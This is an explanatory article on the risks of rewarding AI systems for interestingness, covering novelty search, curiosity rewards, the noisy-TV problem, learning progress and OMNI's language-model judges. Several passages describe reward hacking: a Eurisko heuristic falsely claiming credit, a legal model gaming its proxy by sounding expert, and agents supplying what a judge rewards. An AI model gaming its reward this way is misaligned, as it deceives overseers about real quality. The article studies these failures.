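# Risks of training AI systems to optimise what humans find interesting

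## Why AI systems are given interest as a goal

In artificial intelligence, interestingness is the judged worth of pursuing a task, a problem or an idea. Researchers need a measure of it for systems that choose what to work on, such as programs that invent their own training exercises and language models that propose research projects. These systems can produce candidates indefinitely, so they need a signal to select which ones to spend computing time on. Designers compute how new an output is, ask a language model what people would find interesting, or record what people pay attention to. All of these signals are proxies for whether the output benefits anyone, which is harder to measure. The risks arise because a system that works hard to raise the signal can do so without increasing the benefit.

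The number of candidates can be enormous. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, drew its training tasks from 25 billion possible variants. In wider domains, most candidates are worthless. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) warns that a system free to explore all of mathematics or all proteins may spend its time on obscure theorems and useless proteins. Software that suggests database queries to a business analyst faces a smaller version of the problem. According to *Cube Query Interestingness* (Gkitsakis, Kaloudis and colleagues, 2023), it must pick a few queries from a large pool because computing power and the analyst's attention are limited.

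Designers often don't know exactly what they want an AI system to produce, so they can't specify it as a target and may use interest as the goal instead. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, point out that the AI community itself failed for many years to see the potential of deep neural networks. Progress can also depend on stepping stones, which are intermediate results that look nothing like what they lead to. POET, a program that evolves simulated environments together with the agents that must cope with them, periodically moves agents between environments, and some end up solving environments that direct training could not. A signal of interest lets a system keep a stepping stone whose value nobody can measure yet.

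### Novelty and learnability

An open-ended system is meant to keep producing outputs that are new to an observer and that they can learn from. Hughes and colleagues express this as two inequalities. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as papers, game strategies or aircraft designs. An observer who has seen every artifact up to time $t$ predicts a later artifact, number $T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ is the prediction error. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over chance.

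Novelty requires that for every $t$ and every $T > t$ there is some $T' > T$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at time $t$. However badly this observer predicts artifact $T$, some later artifact is harder still.

Learnability requires that for every $T$ and every $t < t' < T$

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Here the artifact stays fixed while the observer's experience grows. An observer who has seen more of the sequence predicts artifact $T$ better.

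Their informal example is a research student who reads the papers of another laboratory. Suppose the student stops after the tenth paper. The work is novel if, whatever surprise the twentieth paper would bring, a later one would bring more, much as a student of Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder. The work is learnable if a student who has read fifteen papers can guess the contents of the twentieth better than one who has read ten. (Citations exist partly for this purpose.)

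Two imaginary televisions illustrate why novelty and learnability are both necessary. One displays uniform random noise. The observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, after which the prediction error stays constant and the noise is no longer novel. The other television switches every so often to a randomly chosen channel. It keeps surprising the observer, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so there is nothing to learn.

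Whether a system counts as open-ended therefore depends on who is watching and for how long. AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training. A person reading ever harder Wikipedia articles stops learning once they forget the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues concede that their learnability condition is strict, since every further artifact must reduce the error, and they suggest a weaker version in which the error only has to be unlikely to increase. They also note that an open-ended system can leave large gaps. For example, researchers found that strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn could beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, the self-taught game-playing program.

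The inequalities for novelty and learnability do not include benefit. Interest enters through the choice of error measure, because the interesting features of an artifact are those the observer has chosen to learn about. A student reading a paper, for example, studies its method and ignores its font. The hard question of what counts as interesting therefore falls to whoever picks the observer and the error measure. In a working system, the observer usually has to be software too, which Hughes and colleagues call a proxy observer. It steers the system towards what people outside it would find novel and learnable, and the result can be no better than the match between the proxy and those people.

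### Four properties that come apart

People discussing these systems often use four words interchangeably, but an invented output can have any one of the properties they describe without the others.

| Property | Meaning | An output with this property alone |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | It differs from earlier outputs, under a stated measure of difference | A page of random letters |
| Interesting | Someone judges it worth pursuing | A famous old conjecture, proposed yet again, which a panel rates highly, nobody reads about and every attempt fails to settle |
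| Engaging | People give it clicks, time, replies or return visits | A stock chatbot message that breaks off with the promise of a secret; the user replies, and later calls the chat a waste of an evening |
| Useful | It brings a benefit outside the interest signal, such as a skill learned, a result that holds or a goal the user endorses on reflection | A routine software test, identical to last week's, that catches a fault while nobody is watching |

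Most real outputs have several of these properties at once, so it matters how well one predicts another. Science provides some data on this, because citations roughly record what researchers find interesting and replication shows whether a result holds. *Pandora's Box* summarises three projects that repeated published experiments. In psychology, 39% of the repeats gave a significant result, against 97% of the originals. In economics, 61% of 18 studies replicated, as did 62% of 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*. The studies that failed to replicate had been cited more than those that succeeded. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* instead reports that citations do not predict replicability. If either finding is right, learning from citation counts would not help a system find results that hold.

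Yet experts who were asked to predict the replication results beforehand predicted them well, so a field can go on citing findings that its researchers can recognise as shaky. Papers that fail to replicate do lose some citations. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) followed 228 such papers and estimated a modest average fall in citations of 14% over the fourteen years after publication. Citations are an imperfect measure of interest because they also reflect plain attention, and some of them are critical.

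### What people find interesting

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne tied interest to events that are new, complex or unexpected. Paul Silvia later described it as an emotion that arises when people judge both that something is new or complex and that they can understand it. Psychologists call these judgements appraisals, and the second, which Silvia added, is called coping potential. *Aesthetic Emotions and Aesthetic People* reports that interest rose with people's sense of novelty (a coefficient of 0.39) and their sense of understanding (0.28). Confusion also rose with novelty (0.20) but fell with understanding (−0.56). A signal that measures only novelty will therefore reward what confuses people as well as what interests them.

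Silvia's pair looks much like novelty and learnability, though coping potential concerns a single object at a single moment, while learnability concerns whether a whole history helps. The pair is also probably too simple for life outside the laboratory. Dukes, Audrin and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing competing characterizations suggests there might be more than one type*, questioned 993 people: readers of a self-help book, people leaving cinemas and ice-hockey matches, diary keepers, and an online sample who recalled something that had interested them. They compared Silvia's two appraisals with a set of five, which added pleasantness, relevance to one's goals and conflict with social norms. The larger set predicted interest better every time. Goal relevance was the only appraisal that mattered in every group. With all five in the model, novelty had an independent effect only among the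 readers, where its coefficient was, oddly, negative.

In the online sample, the two appraisals explained 0.7% of the variation and the five explained 18%. The exact figures deserve little weight, because most of the variation is unexplained and Dukes and colleagues measured interest by participants' ratings of how intense their emotion was. The better result with five appraisals is consistent with *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* (Erdemli, Audrin and Sander, 2025), which uses relevance and emotional valence, as well as novelty and coping potential, to explain why some gaps in knowledge make people curious and others don't.

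Dukes and colleagues also found signs of more than one type of interest. One cluster of diary entries combined novelty with a breach of norms. They tentatively called this morbid interest, the type that makes drivers slow down to look at a crash. A system that learned what interests people from their reactions would learn about morbid interest too.

Gkitsakis and colleagues reviewed much of the same psychology and concluded that software should not reduce interest to one number, so they score relevance, surprise, novelty and peculiarity separately. Surprise means contradicting a belief, as when an analyst expects sales in Athens of about 100,000 and finds fewer than 50,000. Novelty means supplying something the user had no knowledge of, and peculiarity is distance from earlier queries. In their user study, surprise and relevance seemed to matter most, but surprise lost weight as a session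 went on and novelty gained some, so a fixed formula would have been wrong for part of every session.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Training and selection still usually need a single number, which serves as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what the designer wants. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure loses its value as a measure once people make it a target. Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and might learn to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt for ever.

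Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the distance between goal and proxy as

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ the output, $r^{\star}$ the true value of the output and $\tilde r$ the score it receives. For an interest signal, $r^{\star}$ would be usefulness and $\tilde r$ the interest score. The score compresses many qualities into one number, so very different outputs can tie: a valid proof and a fabricated argument may earn the same mark from a flawed judge. Of the two, the fabrication is usually cheaper to produce. Early in training the score and the quality tend to rise together. Under strong optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system searches for high-scoring outputs, the search reaches unusual outputs of a sort the judge rarely met in its own training, and there the score can climb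 while quality falls.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's division of Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants, and each has a counterpart in the scoring of ideas. The top-scoring idea out of ten thousand will owe part of its score to the judge's error in its favour (regressional). A link between surprise and quality that holds among ordinary ideas may fail among the strangest (extremal). Good ideas may tend to have striking titles, but a striking title does not improve an idea (causal). An agent with aims of its own may work out what the judge rewards and supply that (adversarial). Only the adversarial variant needs anything like intent, so the gap between score and quality widens with optimisation pressure whatever the optimiser is trying to do.

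How much harm comes from optimising a proxy for interest is less settled. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that when a proxy leaves out something that matters, optimisation can cause arbitrarily large losses in what was left out for arbitrarily small gains in the score, and that nobody can identify in advance the point at which this will happen. The argument depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors compared with how often extremely good outputs occur, which has to be measured for each interest signal.

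*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a language model trained on legal reasoning tasks raised its proxy score without becoming more correct. Its answers came to sound like an expert's. They grew longer, used more citations and jargon, and stopped committing to a conclusion. Rewarding novelty can lead to a similar failure, familiar for decades, in which an agent rewarded for failing to predict what it sees seeks out random noise.

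### The designer's aim and the system's incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which an open-ended search can go wrong. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including the unstated wish that nobody is harmed. The explicit incentive is the pressure the algorithm actually applies. Agent incentives are the drives that emerge in any learning agents the search produces.

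They illustrate this with biological evolution, treated for the sake of argument as a project to create beneficial intelligence. Evolution explicitly rewarded survival and reproduction, not intelligence. The agents it produced have their own drives, such as hunger and sexual desire, which once served reproduction but no longer reliably do. People use birth control, and in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does.

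In ordinary optimisation, the explicit incentive is close to the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer chooses an incentive by guessing which creative forces will eventually produce something they want among many other products. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy or a body that allocates research funds. An instruction to pursue what is interesting is a guess of this kind, because it specifies no result and relies on interest leading to good ones.

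They regard the looseness as partly a benefit. Much of what people value, such as justice and intellectual life, came from humans going beyond the incentive that shaped them, and tight control might have eliminated it. The argument is attractive, but it rests on a single run of evolution, and the humans judging that run are products of it. Their other evidence is mixed. Breeders tamed foxes in about thirty generations, so people can sometimes reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But cane toads, released in Australia to control a pest, devastated the ecology and failed to control the pest.

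Reward hacking is also harder to spot when the goal is as loosely defined as interest. If a classifier may be relying on a shortcut, its developers can check for this by testing it on new images. But if a system trained to maximise an interest score spends a week on a strange family of theorems, the score will be high whether it has found a stepping stone to later discoveries or a flaw in the scoring.

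## Formulas for novelty, surprise and learning progress

The oldest interest signals are rules and formulas that a programmer writes by hand. The programmer chooses a measure of interest, such as an output's distance from earlier outputs or the surprise it causes, and the system computes it for every candidate. These signals need no data about people. Because they are explicit, a reader can often work out which useless behaviour will score highly without running the system.

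### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat built the first well-known programs guided by coded rules for what is interesting. One of them, AM, dates from the 1970s and invented mathematical concepts using many heuristics, or rules of thumb. According to Lenat and Brown in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, AM used some heuristics to generate things to try and others to rate the results for utility and "interestingness". It added its discoveries to its vocabulary.

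Its successor, Eurisko, worked in eight domains, including number theory, chip design, naval fleets and the invention of new heuristics. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a record for each concept, with an entry called Worth. The operation of set union, for example, had a Worth of 650. The program chose a topic, then a task from that topic's agenda, then the heuristics to apply. Each task had a rating based on the reasons for doing it. Because those reasons could become outdated, Eurisko recalculated the top task's rating before starting it and put the task back if another now ranked higher.

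Lenat gave every topic its own agenda to keep the program from moving on too soon. Fields of research often seem to stagnate between bursts of discovery, and Lenat argued that a person or machine that leaves a topic whenever progress levels off will make only superficial discoveries in many fields.

A concept's Worth changed with experience. The journalist George Johnson describes how Eurisko designed fleets for a war game called Traveller and found that ships could easily carry enough armour to resist energy guns. The Worth of the energy gun fell from 500 to 100, on a scale up to 1000, so in this case Worth partly reflected the results of simulated battles. Each record also named the concept's creator, at first Lenat and increasingly one of the program's own heuristics.

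AI researchers often retell a story in which one Eurisko heuristic reached a very high Worth by adding its name to the list of creators of valuable discoveries made by other heuristics. If the story is true, it is an early case of reward hacking. When a program varies its rules at random and keeps those with high Worth, a rule that falsely claims credit for discoveries will survive as well as one that makes them.

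Lenat's explanation of AM's success suggests that an interest signal can seem to work because the candidates it is tested on are unusually good. AM made new concepts by altering short pieces of code in the programming language LISP, which is so close to mathematics that a small change to a useful concept often produced another useful one. When Lenat applied the same kind of alteration to heuristics, the new rules were almost always useless or worse. AM had been choosing from unusually good candidates, so its success was weak evidence that its judgements of interest would work on bad ones. For Eurisko, Lenat designed a new language for heuristics in which small changes usually made sense again.

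### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley removed every measure of quality from the search and rewarded only difference (*Abandoning Objectives*, 2011). They wanted to avoid what they call deception, where the steps that raise the score lead away from the goal. For example, someone caught in a Chinese finger trap can't escape by pulling and has to push their fingers together first.

Their algorithm, novelty search, needs a description of what each candidate did. It compares that description with those of the current population and with an archive of past behaviours that were highly novel when they appeared. The novelty of a behaviour $x$ is its mean distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

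$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest behaviour, and the designer chooses both $k$ and the distance measure. A behaviour in a crowded region scores low. The highest-scoring candidates reproduce with small changes, and any behaviour that scores above a threshold enters the archive. If the candidates are controllers for a two-legged robot, falling over in a new way is enough to score well at first. Once the archive holds most of the ways to fall, the robot has to stay up for a while to do anything new.

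Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots that had a fixed time to get through a maze. They compared novelty search, which judged a robot's novelty by where it ended up, with a goal-directed search that rewarded robots for ending close to the goal. Both methods used the same evolutionary algorithm, in which the neural networks controlling the robots started small and grew over the generations. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal. In the easier maze, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials and the goal-directed search 56,334. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, the goal-directed search in 3 and random selection in 4.

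They then removed two of the harder maze's outer walls, so that robots could leave it. Novelty search now succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and goal-directed search in 2, a difference that was not significant. Robots could score as novel indefinitely by stopping at new points in the empty space outside, without learning anything about mazes. In the enclosed version, the only unvisited places were further into the maze, so novelty was a good guide to progress.

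The description of behaviour also affects how well the search works. When Lehman and Stanley recorded 200 positions along each robot's route instead of one, the search did about as well as before, even though the space of possible behaviours was vastly larger. When they described robots only by their distance from the goal, it succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. That description treats two robots as identical if they are equally far from the goal on opposite sides of the maze, so the search can overlook a stepping stone. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (2011) tested the choice of description separately, partly in the same mazes, and also found that it affects how many trials the search needs.

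Much of the judgement about what is interesting therefore goes into choosing the distance measure. Final position is a sensible choice when the task is to reach a place. The equivalent for theorems or research proposals is much less clear, and those domains have few constraints that limit the search as walls limit where a robot can go. Novelty search also needed a separate check for whether a robot had reached the goal, because the novelty score didn't measure that. Later methods, called quality-diversity search, add a measure of performance back into the selection.

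### Prediction error and the noisy television

Another way to code interest is to reward an agent for being wrong about what will happen next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the reward

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t,a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2.$$

The agent sees the image $x_t$ and takes the action $a_t$. The function $\phi$ reduces the next image to a shorter list of features, and the network $f$ predicts those features. The reward is the squared prediction error. Because $f$ keeps training while the agent explores, familiar places become predictable and stop producing reward, so the agent goes elsewhere.

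Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games. The agents never received the game score, yet with one choice of features they scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and harder to predict, so a curious agent hits bricks and collects points as a by-product. The agent also learns to stay alive, because losing all its lives resets the screen to a wall of bricks it has seen many times. When curious agents played both sides of Pong, the rallies became so long that they broke the emulator, which began cycling through random background colours.

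Curious agents often score well in games. Burda and colleagues suggest this is because people design games to keep showing the player something new as they progress. In a few games, though, such as Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random play.

Randomness causes a more basic problem. If the next image depends on chance, even a perfect model will keep making errors, so a system rewarded for error will keep receiving reward. This happens even with noise that fails Hughes and colleagues' test of novelty, because the reward depends on the size of the error and not on whether the error is rising.

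This had long been a thought experiment known as the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues had not seen it in their games, so they built a test for it in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end. Agents that received only this reward never found it, while agents with added curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. Then they put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

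*Beyond Surprise* (2023) used a version of the test in which the agent carried the television with it and could turn left, turn right, move forward or watch TV at any moment. The paper mainly tested random network distillation, which rewards an agent for failing to predict the output of a fixed, randomly generated network. The method was supposed to avoid the problem because that output involves no chance, but every new random image is still an unfamiliar input, and the agent's curiosity reward was highest when it watched TV. Adding a memory of past surprises, so that the agent was rewarded for new kinds of surprise, weakened the attraction without removing it. The agent with this memory was the only curious one to beat an agent with no curiosity, and the improvement was moderate (an average return of 0.9 against 0.85).

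Other remedies also have limits. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reviews a method that keeps only those features of an image that help to identify the agent's last action. This should filter out a television that changes by itself, but not one the agent controls with a remote. Counting visits to each state reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds, but becomes impractical when almost every state is unique. Burda and colleagues point out that the trap can also occur without true randomness, because a weak model, a poor learning algorithm or a partial view of the world makes events just as unpredictable to the agent.

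### Compression progress and learning progress

The first proposed solution to the noisy television problem was to reward the decrease in prediction error rather than its size. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced prediction error as a curiosity reward in 1991 and proposed a version of this solution the same year. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) extended the idea to beauty, science, music and jokes.

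Compression progress starts from the fact that a learner who finds a regularity in its data can store the data in less space. Let $L(p,h)$ be the number of bits that a compression program $p$ needs to record the history $h$ of everything observed so far. When learning turns $p_{\text{old}}$ into $p_{\text{new}}$, the reward in its simplest form is

$$L(p_{\text{old}},h) - L(p_{\text{new}},h).$$

Suppose a learner stores a thousand alternating zeros and ones as 1,000 separate bits. When it notices the alternation, it needs only about 20 bits, so it earns a reward of about 980 for the bits saved. After that, it can save almost no more. A thousand coin flips take about 1,000 bits however long the learner studies them, so they earn no reward. The learner's old and new programs must both encode the same complete history, so a learner that forgets an old regularity needs more bits.

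Learning progress applies the same idea to one task at a time and is easier to compute. If $\bar e_t$ is the average error on a task over recent attempts, then

$$LP_t = \bar e_{t-w} - \bar e_t,$$

where $w$ sets how far back the comparison reaches. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, designers use the rise in its success rate.

A fair coin shows the difference between rewarding error and rewarding progress. Write heads as 1 and tails as 0, and let the predictor answer with a number $q$. Its expected squared error is

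$$\tfrac12(1-q)^2 + \tfrac12 q^2 = \tfrac14 + \left(q-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

The best prediction for the coin is $q = \tfrac12$, which leaves an error of 0.25 that no amount of learning can remove. An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore collects 0.25 per flip for ever. The predictor starts out just as uncertain about a lamp that alternates between red and green, but it learns the lamp's pattern over a few stages of training.

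| Stage | Coin: error | Coin: progress | Lamp: error | Lamp: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | – |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that follows the error reward stays with the coin, while one that follows learning progress ignores the coin and watches the lamp only while there is something to learn. A related measure, Bayesian surprise, is how far evidence shifts a belief, and some systems use it to score research ideas.

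In practice, an agent has to estimate its progress from limited data. Suppose it measures its success rate at guessing the coin in blocks of ten flips. The rate will differ from one block to the next by about 0.18 on average, by chance. If losses count against the agent, the gains and losses cancel out over time. But some designs reward the absolute change, so that the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting, and these designs again reward it for guessing the coin. If a design rewards gains and ignores losses, an agent can collect reward repeatedly by forgetting a task and relearning it.

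Longer blocks reduce the noise but make the signal react more slowly. A task can also show no progress for a long time before the learner suddenly masters it, and a system that follows recent progress will probably have moved to another task by then. Lenat tried to prevent this superficiality by keeping Eurisko on one topic. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, suggests that curiosity may use different signals at different time scales, and that novelty, surprise or prediction error may guide attention from moment to moment. Oudeyer considers curiosity over long periods perhaps the field's hardest problem.

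### Learnable but trivial variations

Even a perfect estimate of learning progress leaves a problem. Add up the lamp's progress in the table and the total is 0.25, exactly the error it started with. This holds in general, because the intermediate errors cancel:

$$(e_0-e_1)+(e_1-e_2)+\dots+(e_{n-1}-e_n) = e_0-e_n.$$

The total reward from a task cannot exceed the agent's initial error on it, so the agent needs a steady supply of new tasks to keep getting reward. The formula doesn't require those tasks to matter. For example, a lamp could repeat a fixed sequence of twenty randomly chosen colours. The agent would learn the sequence, collect the reward and move on to another lamp with a different sequence. Even with only two colours, there are more than a million such sequences to learn.

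The formula gives some protection against repetition. A learner that has understood addition will make few errors on a new pair of numbers, so further sums bring little reward. The protection fails when each variation has to be learned separately. Knowing one telephone number does not help with learning the next, so each new number brings the full reward. Exercises that share a useful principle bring less and less reward as the learner grasps it. Rewarding learning progress can therefore favour unrelated facts over knowledge that transfers.

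Hughes and colleagues' learnability condition would rule out such unrelated facts, but a long series of obscure theorems could still satisfy it. This problem led to OMNI, a system that combines learning progress with a language model's judgement of which tasks are interesting.

### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

People also explore without a score, so researchers can test how well the formulas describe human exploration and how far agents get by following them. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 children aged 8 to 12, 24 adults and several kinds of trained agent in Crafter, a simplified game similar to Minecraft. Players gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters. The people watched a short video about the controls and then played for up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal or visible score.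 Each agent had a million time steps. The experimenters measured exploration by how much of the map players covered and how many achievements they reached, such as making a wooden pickaxe, which players need to mine coal.

They also computed three measures from each player's record. Entropy is high when a player spreads their time over many different states:

$$H(S) = -\sum_{s} p(s)\log p(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$. Information gain rewards actions that the player has rarely tried in a given state. Its total for an action tried $N$ times is $\log(1+N)$, so the first attempt adds 0.69 and the hundredth about 0.01. Empowerment measures control:

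$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S';A \mid s).$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the action $A$ and the next state $S'$, which is how much one can tell about the action from its result. An agent choosing between four doors that lead to different rooms has 2 bits of empowerment. An agent choosing between four buttons that each switch a television to a random channel has none, so rewarding empowerment avoids at least this kind of noisy television problem.

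Some agents were trained with a reward based on entropy, and others with a reward based on information gain. Adults did better than both kinds of agent on all five exploration scores. The information-gain agents did about as well as the children except in covering the map, while the entropy agents did worse than the children on all but one score. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Lidayan, Du and colleagues report that agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar performance.

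Part of the gap reflects what people already knew. They recognise a tree and can guess that an axe will cut it. Most had also played Minecraft, although this made little difference to their performance. The agents had no such knowledge, but they received labels for the objects around them instead of raw images. Agents trained directly on the achievements averaged about as many achievements per life as adults, so the learning method could find much of what the game offered when the reward was for finding it.

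The agents trained to maximise entropy had lower measured entropy than the other trained agents. Lidayan and colleagues suggest this is because they measured entropy over a short description of each state, covering what the player faced and carried, but rewarded the agents for entropy over everything in view. An agent can then earn reward from meaningless variation, such as a slightly different arrangement of trees, which is a milder form of the noisy-TV problem.

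Adults who explored further also scored higher on all three measures. Children who explored further scored higher on entropy and empowerment but not on information gain, perhaps because they tried many actions that had no effect. These are correlations in small groups, so they don't show that people seek any of these quantities. A skilled player will visit more states and gain more control whatever their motive. The result for information gain is also fragile, since the preprint found no significant link for adults either. None of the agents trained on empowerment, which takes a lot of computation, so we don't know whether it would have closed the gap. The study didn't test learning progress either, although the preprint cites evidence that people prefer tasks on which they expect to improve.

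Goals may be part of what the formulas leave out. Many players talked to themselves, and children who more often stated a goal, such as needing to get wood, reached more achievements (a correlation of 0.80). That figure comes from only ten children, and keen players may simply talk more about their plans. Agents without a set goal can also produce things that look purposeful. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) describes an MIT study in which agents left to themselves invented games and built temples, and one called Eko spelled out its name in blocks. Entropy would not distinguish a temple from a heap of the same blocks if the player had seen each equally often. Lidayan and colleagues recommend rewards that ignore low-level variation and respond to meaningful structure, but a designer then needs a way to specify which structure is meaningful.

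## Language models as judges of which tasks are interesting

A designer can ask a language model which structure is meaningful instead of specifying it. People write a great deal about what interests or bores them, and a model trained on that writing can imitate their judgements without anyone defining interest. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *OMNI* for choosing an agent's training tasks. They call the language model a model of interestingness. They give it a list of what the agent can already do and ask which of the other tasks are interesting.

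### How OMNI chooses tasks

OMNI starts from learning progress. At intervals during training, it tests the agent on every task and corrects the success rate for what random actions would achieve. It keeps a running average of this rate, $p_{\text{recent}}$, and a slower one, $p_{\text{gradual}}$. Progress on the task is

$$LP = \left|f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})\right|, \qquad f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.1 + 0.8\,p}.$$

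The function $f$ magnifies differences between low success rates. A gap between 10% and 20% counts as 0.19, while a gap between 80% and 90% counts as 0.015, so the agent practises most on skills it is just beginning to acquire.

OMNI then sorts the tasks by elimination. It puts the task with the highest success rate, such as collecting wood, in the interesting set. It then prompts the language model to identify which remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can do this one, which might rule out collecting two or more pieces of wood. OMNI does the same with the remaining task that has the highest success rate, such as placing a table, and continues until it has sorted every task. It repeats the process as the agent improves.

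Finally, OMNI multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and picks training tasks in proportion to their weights. Suppose the agent is making equal progress on 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones. Without the labels, the interesting tasks get 15/105 of the training, or 14%. With them, the boring tasks have a combined weight of only 0.09, and the interesting share is

$$\frac{15}{15 + 90 \times 0.001} = \frac{15}{15.09} \approx 99.4\%.$$

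With a multiplier this small, the two kinds of labelling error have very different effects. If the model labels a boring task as interesting, the agent spends about one training attempt in 16 on it. If the model labels an interesting task as boring, the task gets about one attempt in 14,000, so the agent will hardly practise it until the label changes.

### Results in three environments

Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with choosing tasks uniformly at random and with using learning progress alone. They ran each method ten times in each of three environments: a version of Crafter without the need to survive, BabyAI (a grid world where the agent follows instructions such as picking up an object and then opening a door), and AI2-THOR (a realistic simulated kitchen). The table gives the median number of tasks learned. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time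 in Crafter and BabyAI, or more than 60% of the time in AI2-THOR.

| Environment | Tasks counted | Uniform choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1,364 sequences of instructions | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | Tasks sampled during training | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The clearest result is from Crafter, where the task list also contained 90 boring tasks, which were repeats such as collecting five pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. Choosing tasks by learning progress avoided the impossible tasks but spent training on the repeats. OMNI hardly trained on the repeats, yet its agents learned more tasks even counting the repeats (82 against 55). This is probably because the harder tasks require several pieces of wood or stone, so an agent practises collecting them anyway.

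In BabyAI, OMNI doubled the number of tasks learned, but from a very low base. Its average success rate across all tasks was 0.75%, compared with 0.59% for learning progress alone.

The kitchen experiment had no fixed list of tasks. In OMNI, GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote the code to check whether the agent had completed them. The other two methods used randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard for the agent. Since the prompt asked GPT-4 for tasks that were both learnable and interesting, much of OMNI's lead may come from choosing tasks the agent could learn.

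### Whose idea of boring?

Zhang and colleagues created the boring tasks in Crafter and also put their idea of boring into the prompt. In its three worked examples, repeats of a task the agent had mastered were boring and everything else was interesting. In the BabyAI prompt, they likewise explained that recombinations of mastered instructions were not interesting. The experiments therefore show that a language model can apply a rule of this sort across a long list of tasks. They are weaker evidence that it would recognise a kind of boring task the researchers had not thought of.

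A comparison with a hand-made judge has the same limitation. In Crafter, this judge labelled the 15 tasks the designers had chosen as interesting and all the others as boring. OMNI's agents did almost as well as agents trained with these labels, so the language model closely reproduced the designers' labels.

Zhang and colleagues ran two further tests in Crafter with different types of boring task. In one, they added boring tasks that combined other tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. Agents trained with OMNI learned 11 of the 15 interesting tasks, as did those trained with the hand-made judge, while those trained with learning progress alone learned 9.

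The other test added synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". The language model wrongly labelled these boring, as most people would. The agent received each word as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input showed that the two verbs meant the same, and it had to learn each instruction separately. Over all the tasks, including repeats, the agent learned 307 with OMNI and 302 with learning progress alone, a negligible gain. It learned 389 with the hand-made judge, which counted the synonyms as interesting. When Zhang and colleagues added to OMNI's prompt that the agent did not understand language, it learned 393.

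A person's sense of what is redundant can therefore be wrong for a learner with different knowledge. Someone noticed the error in this case because they could compare the results with a hand-made judge, which would not exist in a domain too large to label by hand. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) instead treats interestingness as a way to predict future compression progress, which ties it to what the system itself can still learn.

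### Filtering with a judge and optimising against it

OMNI uses its judge as a filter, and no part of the system learns to raise the interest score. The language model labels tasks that come from elsewhere, and the agent earns reward for completing a task regardless of its label. Even in the kitchen environment, where GPT-4 wrote the tasks, it was not rewarded for writing ones that a judge would label interesting.

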